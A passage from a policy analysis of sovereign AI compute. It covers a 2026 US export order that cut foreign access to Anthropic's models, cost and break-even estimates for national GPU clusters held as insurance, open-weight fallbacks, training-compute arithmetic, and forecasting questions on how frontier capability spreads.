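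The order's weak legal grounds did not help customers much. Four House members from both parties asked on 18 June what evidence Commerce had and what would end the order, according to *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the order ended through negotiation. On 26 June Commerce allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept Fable 5 restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic says the organisations it could reconnect at this stage were American.

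Commerce withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models.

American allies received no exemption at first. The cut-off reportedly reached Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and Britain's AI Security Institute (Digital Watch, *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*). The economic damage was probably small. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses stopped mid-task, but few can have come to depend on a three-day-old model. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still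 on sale.

### When is an idle cluster worth its cost?

The case for insurance rests mainly on timing. Anthropic's customers lost access without warning, and a new data centre takes years to build, so a government that waits for a cut-off before building is too late. Renting compute would also be difficult, because every other country that had lost access would be trying to rent it too, and many of the largest cloud companies are American.

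Good relations with Washington don't remove the risk either. Foreign governments had done nothing to provoke the June order, which grew out of an argument between an American company and its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. A fallback might also make a deliberate cut-off less likely, since there is less to gain from threatening a country that can manage without the service.

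Reserve capacity is worth buying if:

yearly cost − value of ordinary use < yearly probability of a cut-off × loss avoided

The loss avoided includes only what the cluster itself prevents, so it is close to zero if users could switch to another foreign model.

Under the earlier assumptions of $40,000 per GPU, a four-year life and running costs of $0.60 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 5,000 GPUs costs about $76 million a year. Suppose it can serve 200,000 public employees, each of whom would lose $20 worth of work a day if all American models became unavailable. If an open-weight model on the cluster recovered three quarters of that, the cluster would save $3 million per working day. The table gives the yearly probability of such a loss of access at which the cluster breaks even. For the half-used cluster, ordinary use is valued at October's H100 rent of $2.74 an hour.

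| | Cut-off of 12 working days, as in June | Cut-off of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | $36 million | $375 million |
| Break-even, cluster idle in normal times | Never | 20% a year |
| Break-even, cluster half used in normal times | 45% a year | 4% a year |

The insurance argument is a much better defence of a moderately busy cluster than of an empty one. A cluster kept idle for emergencies pays off only if a six-month loss of all American models happens at least about once every five years. If the cluster is half used, once every 23 years is enough. Moving all the ordinary users off the machines for six months would cost up to $30 million, which hardly changes the result. Above about 64% use, the cluster pays for itself without any cut-off.

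The result depends heavily on the $20 daily loss. If AI did more of each employee's work and the daily loss were $100, the six-month thresholds would fall to about 4% and 1%. That is a good reason to expect the insurance to become more valuable over time.

The probability of a long, general cut-off, which is what would justify the cluster, is harder to guess because there is no precedent for one. The June order lasted 18 days and covered two models from one company. A contract with a second foreign supplier would have covered most of what customers lost, at very little cost, so the cluster is worth having only as insurance against something broader. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, since foreigners could not use the newest models from two companies on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's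 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners.

### What a state could run the next morning

Owning GPUs would not have restored foreign governments' access to Fable 5, because they had no copy of the model to run. They could have run an open-weight model if they had already downloaded one and had engineers who knew how to serve it to thousands of people.

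Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much hardware the best of these models need. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 tightly connected chips. The 5,000-GPU cluster could hold at most 78 copies, each serving about 2,600 of the 200,000 employees. That seems feasible for occasional questions but not if everyone runs AI agents all day. With a smaller model, the cluster could handle more use.

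Existing national clusters are not set up for emergency use. To use South Korea's pool this way, the ministry would have to lift its ban on running services, take chips back from laboratories and perhaps rewire the machines. A cluster can serve as insurance only if those powers and plans are in place beforehand.

How well an open-weight model can replace a closed one depends on the job. Shamir argues that most work in the European economy doesn't need the most capable model, and that open-weight models are only months behind. Cyber defence is the important exception. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July test of the open-weight Kimi K3, run jointly by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. On 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated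 company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. These tests measure attack, but defenders need similar skills to find flaws before attackers do. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on government policy. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, argued against tying safeguards to publication itself, and a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia defended open weights as a security tool. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models. Neither government can easily delete a copy that another state already has, which is why Woodward and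 Rogoyski advise keeping the weights on local machines instead of relying on a hosted service.

### The chips are American too

Sovereign compute projects depend heavily on American suppliers. In CNAS's index, about three fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects, and probably more, because some entries don't say which chips they use. Of the 25 national models that disclose which model they build on, 14 use Meta's Llama.

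About half of the projects added since January 2026 disclose no foreign partner, a sign that reliance on foreign technology may be falling. But a project can buy Nvidia chips without calling Nvidia a partner, and CNAS finds it hard to envision any project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

Sovereign compute can still be useful insurance even if Washington can cut off chips as easily as models, because losing new chips is very different from losing the use of installed ones. An export order stops new deliveries and, depending on how Commerce writes it, could also stop spare parts, software updates and help from the manufacturer's engineers. It doesn't by itself stop a GPU in a government building from running a model already stored there. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, though buyers largely have to take that on trust.

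A cut-off would wear the cluster down slowly. Even if a tenth of its chips failed every year and the owner could replace none of them, 81% would still work after two years. Security holes in unpatched software would be a more immediate problem, though the operator could reduce the danger by disconnecting the cluster from the internet. An American order would become a serious problem once the chips needed replacing, so a country near the end of a four-year replacement cycle has much less protection than one that has just taken delivery. Buying part of the cluster every year would keep the whole cluster from needing replacement at the same time.

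A data center's operator may matter more than the maker of its chips. During the June order, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access when direct customers did. Oracle runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, so an order to Oracle could disrupt it overnight even though the GPUs are in the emirate. Sakura's GPUs in Japan and Isambard-AI in Bristol use the same kind of chips but have domestic operators, so they offer better protection.

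Shamir proposes using data centres as leverage instead. Leading AI companies are short of computing, and by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor. He argues that if Europe hosted their models, restricting European access would hurt the American companies more, which might make Washington hesitate. But Anthropic depended on foreign customers in June and still switched its models off within hours, because the order applied to the company wherever its servers were. Hosting an American developer therefore gives a state some influence but almost no fallback if Washington restricts access.

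### Woodward and Rogoyski's cheaper precautions

Woodward and Rogoyski think that training frontier models is out of reach for almost every state, and that a cluster should be only one of several precautions. The first they propose is for governments to negotiate guarantees like those they seek for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Such guarantees would have helped most in June, when Commerce had published no criteria, but they could be hard to enforce against a government that cites national security.

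On the technical side, the paper advises important organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to test regularly whether they can switch to an open-weight model hosted in their own country. Small states could share machines, as European countries do through EuroHPC. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Measure | Indicative cost | Protects against |
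|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of foreign models |
| Legal control over data and audits of AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapting models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the market |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

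The $200 million purchase price of the 5,000-GPU cluster falls within the first row. A government that bought the cluster without the staff in the last row would repeat the mistake of the Chinese centres whose operators couldn't use their own chips. Woodward and Rogoyski also rank ordinary security ahead of training models. Most AI-assisted attacks so far have exploited unpatched systems and weak passwords, and a government can fix both without GPUs.

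They answer three objections. The first is that export controls on software always fail, as American limits on encryption did in the 1990s, so dependence is harmless. They reply that controls could lock a country out for months or years before failing. The second is that AI progress may level off, which would let older models catch up. They would welcome that but think it unwise to plan on it, and progress since they wrote supports their caution.

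The most important objection to the insurance case is that the June export order was an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to use a power again once they have shown they have it. Reviews before release are also becoming normal, following an executive order of 2 June. But this partly weakens their case, because officials who examine a model before it goes on sale are less likely to recall it suddenly afterwards. Foreign customers may then get the best models late instead of losing them overnight. That delay is a real disadvantage, especially in cyber defence, but it wouldn't interrupt hospitals or tax offices, because their systems don't yet depend on unreleased models.

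### What governments changed

The order was discussed at the G7 summit in Evian, where the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset", according to Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, quoted in Fortune (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe.

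Few policies changed as a direct result of the order. The clearest case is France, which said it would replace the American data analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier and cited the Anthropic cut-off, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. That decision concerns software, not GPUs. The EU opened bidding for its gigafactories seven weeks after the order, but it had announced them in 2025. Most of the new projects CNAS counted in the first half of 2026 also predate the order.

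A larger response may take years. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American surveillance, and he expects a similar loss of trust now. After the leaks, European customers looked for local data centres, and Europe's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending data to the United States. The same worries created the market for Microsoft Cloud Deutschland, but its customers' fear of a foreign government faded while they still disliked paying extra.

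A government that wanted its cluster to serve as insurance would store model weights, rehearse the switch and write rules for taking over the machines in an emergency. South Korea's new rule on reclaiming idle GPUs has a different aim, but by the calculation above, keeping the GPUs busier also makes the insurance cheaper, provided the ministry can take them back when it needs them.

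## What sovereign compute implies for how frontier capability spreads

A state can get advanced AI in four ways. It can train a model itself, use its own cluster to run a model that somebody else trained, buy access to a foreign model, or host the developer that makes one. A cluster kept as insurance serves the second of these. A country's own computing matters much more for some of these routes than for others.

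| Route | What the state needs | What sovereign compute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Chips, researchers, data and money for the next model | A place to train, though the UAE trained Falcon on rented American chips |
| Run open weights | A downloaded model and engineers who can serve it | Control over the service, and a fallback in a cut-off |
| Buy access | Money and a willing supplier abroad | Almost nothing day to day |
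| Host a foreign developer | Land, power and export licences | The site itself, while the tenant keeps the model |

Governments usually announce their clusters with the first route in mind, but the second is where the machines make the most difference.

### One training run

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A large run might get 35% of that. The length of a run is then:

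days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400)

| Machine | H100 equivalents | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 61 | 607 |
| Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer | 10,752 | 31 | 308 |
| Medium EU gigafactory, first stage | 25,000 | 13 | 132 |
| Large EU gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 3 | 33 |

These figures assume that the machine does nothing else. Isambard-AI would have to turn away all other users for twenty months, and the model would be out of date before training ended. The run is practical on 25,000 chips. It takes about 79 million H100-hours, which would cost $218 million at October's rental prices, and several governments could afford that.

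Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on Anthropic's training in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP across all stages of training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So a cluster the size of JUPITER could, in theory, do the computing for most of this year's Claude models in under five months each.

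Because the statement covers only "most", it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. He guesses that the first stage of the training run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would keep 100,000 H100s busy for sixteen months.

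The thread began with a worry that if frontier models need less computing than people thought, more states and companies could train one unnoticed, despite international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large clusters. Nesov answers that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows. But the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run has already spread. Isambard-AI, Alps, JUPITER and Japan's ABCI 3.0 could each finish one in about two months or less. Anthropic now wants regulators to use 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for large developers' models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

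### What a frontier developer has besides chips

The final training run is only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final runs of released ones. If the final run takes a fifth of the total, a model with a 10²⁶ FLOP final run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP overall, or about 45,000 H100s running continuously for a year. Isambard-AI would need more than eight years to do the same work.

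Experiments matter because methods now account for much of the difference between models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, also from OpenAI, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the scores come from different test settings, but the direction is clear enough. Reinforcement learning produced gains that pretraining loss doesn't capture, and a government doesn't get the training methods by buying chips.

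Developers also guard these methods. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A simple model shows how staff and computing limit each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

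software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose a national laboratory had as much computing as a leading developer but a tenth of its research labour. It would progress at about 28% of the leader's speed, and doubling its chips without hiring anyone would raise that to about 38%. These numbers are only illustrative because the exponents are a modelling choice, but the empty Chinese centres and perhaps some Korean laboratories ran into the same problem of having too little labour for their chips. Labour here includes AI systems that write code and run experiments, and a leading developer can use its newest model for this before anyone else can buy it.

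Data is another constraint. Public text is enough to pretrain a respectable model, but reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers and feedback from skilled people. Companies with many paying users collect some of this through their normal business, while national laboratories have to commission it.

A country then has to repeat the whole effort. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a site that equalled the record on its opening day would have a twenty-eighth of the record capacity four years later, just as its chips needed replacing. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of the leading edge at two to three and a half times a year, and few finance ministries plan for spending that grows that fast.

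### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus shows what a well-run public machine and a competent team can produce. ETH Zurich and EPFL built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which operates the Alps supercomputer. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb used for SK Telecom's A.X K1, training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times as much as A.X K1.

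The team's technical report estimates that the run takes about 90 days on 4,096 of Alps's chips, including interruptions. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $24 million at October's rent, or $15 million at the $1.74 an hour assumed earlier for owning and running a GPU, excluding salaries. The chips did useful arithmetic at about 20% of their rated speed, compared with 35% in the table above. At 20%, a 10²⁶ run on 25,000 H100s would take 231 days instead of 132. A first-time team should probably plan for 20%.

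On six tests of general language understanding, the 70-billion-parameter version of Switzerland's Apertus averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and 69.8% for a slightly larger Qwen model from Alibaba. Meta reported using 7 million GPU-hours for its model, and the Swiss team got a similar result with a similar amount of computing. But Llama 3.1 was already thirteen months old and free to download when Apertus was released, and Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open models at the time.

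The Swiss gained other things for their money. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, so anyone can check what went into the model, and they put unusual emphasis on small languages such as Romansh. Ticino's translation system is one sign that Apertus is being used. The telecoms company Swisscom offered it to business customers from the start, but there seem to be no public figures for how many took it up. The engineers who trained Apertus are also better placed to judge and adapt foreign models, although that benefit is hard to measure.

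### Who has the chips

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, China about 10%, and all other countries together 18%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. If China's share held steady, the other countries' share fell to about 12%. CNAS counted 41 new sovereign AI projects in the same months. Those projects will take years to show up in chip deliveries, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the other countries are starting from a small share.

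These national figures are estimates from customs records and production data. China's are the least certain because smuggled chips may make up a third of its total. Its industry ministry's count for June equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is around 5% of the world total below, half the share Epoch estimates. The ministry may count fewer machines or rate them differently.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that about 60 very large sites hold the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100 equivalents.

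| Project | H100 equivalents | Share of the mid-2026 world total |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.01% |
| South Korea's state-owned pool | About 27,000 | 0.06% |
| One 100,000-chip campus | 100,000 | 0.23% |
| All seven EU gigafactories, complete | 600,000 | 1.4% |

Broadcom shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 for Google's in-house processor line alone, by Epoch AI's count. That is more than three times what all seven gigafactories would have when complete.

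*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. Chinese companies rent machines in Malaysia, and OpenAI is to use the Abu Dhabi campus. Ownership is more concentrated than the chips' locations suggest, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Model training is even more concentrated. In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated training compute in a database of notable models, though the database covers only models with compute estimates.

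### How far the models lag

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Soon afterwards, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The three-month average includes years when Meta published some of the strongest open models. Chinese companies now publish them, so seven months is probably the better guide to how far open models currently lag.

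Cyber tests give more recent evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that at the end of March 2026 no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company network. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed one in July. If the two tests are the same, as their descriptions suggest, K3 was less than four months behind the first public model to complete it. But K3 was much less reliable than the leading American models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average compared with their 28.5. Counting only first successes therefore gives a shorter lag than a hospital or ministry would notice in daily use.

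Nobody seems to publish a regular figure for how far models from outside the United States and China trail the frontier. Apertus matched an open American model that was thirteen months old and had itself trailed the best closed models, so Apertus was probably at least a year and a half behind the frontier. France's Mistral, with far more money and staff, should do better. But a government will usually get capability sooner by downloading a model than by training one.

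### Cheaper capability, faster leaders

The best argument for expecting capability to spread to countries with modest machines is that better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 cut this requirement by about a factor of three. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and Isambard-AI could train it in roughly ten weeks.

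The leaders benefit from the same methods, usually first. Suppose a leader's methods and computing each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. A follower that started with a tenth of the leader's computing, used the same methods and grew at the same rate would stay about 13 months behind. A follower that bought its chips only once would gain only from the methods and fall another six months behind every year. After four years, its lag would be about three years. Both cases assume, in the follower's favor, that the methods reach it immediately.

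Old chips also fall behind faster than their rated speed suggests. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips are much better at this work. H100 equivalents therefore overstate the capacity of an ageing national cluster whose main job is to run models.

AI is also speeding up AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive would also give them more chips. The disagreement matters for countries trying to catch up. If most of the acceleration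 comes from AI labour, they could in principle buy some of that labour from the same companies, at least while those companies are allowed to sell it, but if most of it comes from computing, they need the chips.

Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the world's computing. But their supply of computing could tighten, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Most national clusters that run open-weight models will depend on which models those developers can still train and choose to publish.

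### The ability to absorb a technology

In a 1990 paper on "absorptive capacity", Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows. Firms that do their own research are therefore better at using other people's. This is a reasonable defence of projects like Apertus, because even if the model is worse than a free alternative, the team that built it can tell a ministry which foreign model to use and explain its failures.

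The historical record is less encouraging about use. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over two centuries, technologies reached poorer countries with shorter delays, but the gap in how intensively countries used them widened. A first national GPU cluster counts as arrival, but forecasts of capability should pay more attention to how intensively countries use the technology.

Tran's *Who Can Change Course* (2026), a review of 72 works, applies these ideas to AI sovereignty. He calls the gap between possessing a resource and using it the conversion problem. He also adds a condition that most computing plans ignore, which is whether a country can still change course after committing itself. A ministry that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets and retrain staff, even when it has every legal right to leave. Tran chose his sources by judgement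 and doesn't estimate how much any of his conditions matter, so the review is more useful as a checklist than as evidence.

A Portuguese experiment suggests how little hardware a skilled group needs for a narrow task. The government's website has a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, built a rival chatbot at the University of Lisbon. It searches the site's pages and gives up to three of them to a small open model, which uses them to answer the question. It runs on a single machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, less than one H100 has. They tested it with 146 questions, each in a plain and a wordier form, and concluded that small models could provide the same level of service. They designed both the test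 and the rival chatbot, and looking up forms is an easy task for a chatbot. The scarce resource was a team that already specialised in Portuguese language models.

### Discounting an announcement

Counting announced chips as if they existed can greatly inflate a country's total. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the UAE second in the world, with 23.1 million H100 equivalents, apparently because it includes planned sites. That would be more than half of the world's total in mid-2026, yet Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has only a few thousand GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tracker, is better because it separates GPUs that are deployed, being installed or only announced, and avoids counting the same chip under both its operator and its tenant.

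Suppose a government announces a campus with 100,000 H100 equivalents. The table uses illustrative rates to show how much of that capacity would be left at the end of the third year. Each percentage applies to the amount left in the row above.

| Stage | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Financed | 30,000 (30%) | 60,000 (60%) | 90,000 (90%) |
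| Powered, with chips installed | 15,000 (50%) | 42,000 (70%) | 81,000 (90%) |
| Allocated to users | 10,500 (70%) | 33,600 (80%) | 77,000 (95%) |
| In use, on average | 4,200 (40%) | 20,200 (60%) | 69,300 (90%) |
| Producing released models or working services | 1,300 (30%) | 10,100 (50%) | 48,500 (70%) |

In the middle case, a tenth of the announced chips, or 10,100, would do what the government promised. Running for a year at 35% efficiency, they could supply about 10²⁶ FLOP to train a single model, but only a fifth of that if the team also had to run its experiments on the same chips.

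The rates should come from finished projects, as in reference class forecasting, and not from the plan. For finance, nearly two thirds of the EU's planned gigafactory capacity still depends on a budget that has not been adopted. For power, Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a range of 22 to 42 months, so only some countries fall within a three-year horizon. Average use ranges from 51.8% in South Korea's pool to about 90% at Isambard-AI. The last row is mostly guesswork because no operator publishes the share of its computing hours that produces something people use.

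The choice of unit and the purpose of the project can change the answer as much as the rates do. By EuroHPC's conversion, 100,000 Rubin chips equal about 730,000 H100s. A campus rented to a foreign developer can be full and still leave the host with almost nothing in the last row.

Growth elsewhere also shrinks a national project's share of the world's computing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the world's AI computing has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that sales since 2024 have grown 2.5 times a year, which suggests that growth in the total will slow towards that rate. Even at the slower rate, the 42,000 working chips in the middle case would fall from 0.1% of the world's computing today to about 0.006% in three years.

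### Questions a forecaster could track

These four questions cover training, open weights, hosting, and the use of machines that a state already owns. The chances are rough starting points.

| Question | Resolves yes if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Will state-backed computing produce a near-frontier model outside the United States and China by 31 December 2028? | A developer based elsewhere trains a model from scratch, with at least half of the final run on government-owned or subsidised chips, and it matches the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from twelve months before its release | 10% |
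| Will open-weight models stay within nine months of the frontier? | On 31 December 2027, the best open-weight model scores at least as high on that index as the best model of any kind released by 31 March 2027 | 75% |
| Will the Abu Dhabi campus reach 500 megawatts by 31 December 2027? | The operator, or Epoch AI's database of large data centres, reports that much capacity running with chips installed | 40% |
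| Will South Korea's state-owned GPU pool be well used in 2027? | By 31 March 2028, an official or parliamentary document reports average utilisation of at least 70% over any three consecutive months of 2027 | 25% |

The first probability is low because no government-backed model trained from scratch in CNAS's index has come close. It would be lower still if a company like Mistral couldn't rent part of a gigafactory. The question also depends on developers disclosing where they trained their models. The second probability is based on a lag that has averaged well under nine months, and it allows somewhat for the possibility that Washington or Beijing will restrict open releases.

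In Abu Dhabi, the first 200 megawatts of buildings took nineteen months. Another 300 megawatts, with chips, would have to follow in about a year, during a war, which is possible if several buildings are worked on at once. In South Korea, taking back idle chips might raise use to about 62% by the earlier estimate, still below the threshold. The South Korean question also resolves no if the ministry publishes nothing, so a no could mean either that chips sat idle or that the ministry did not report.
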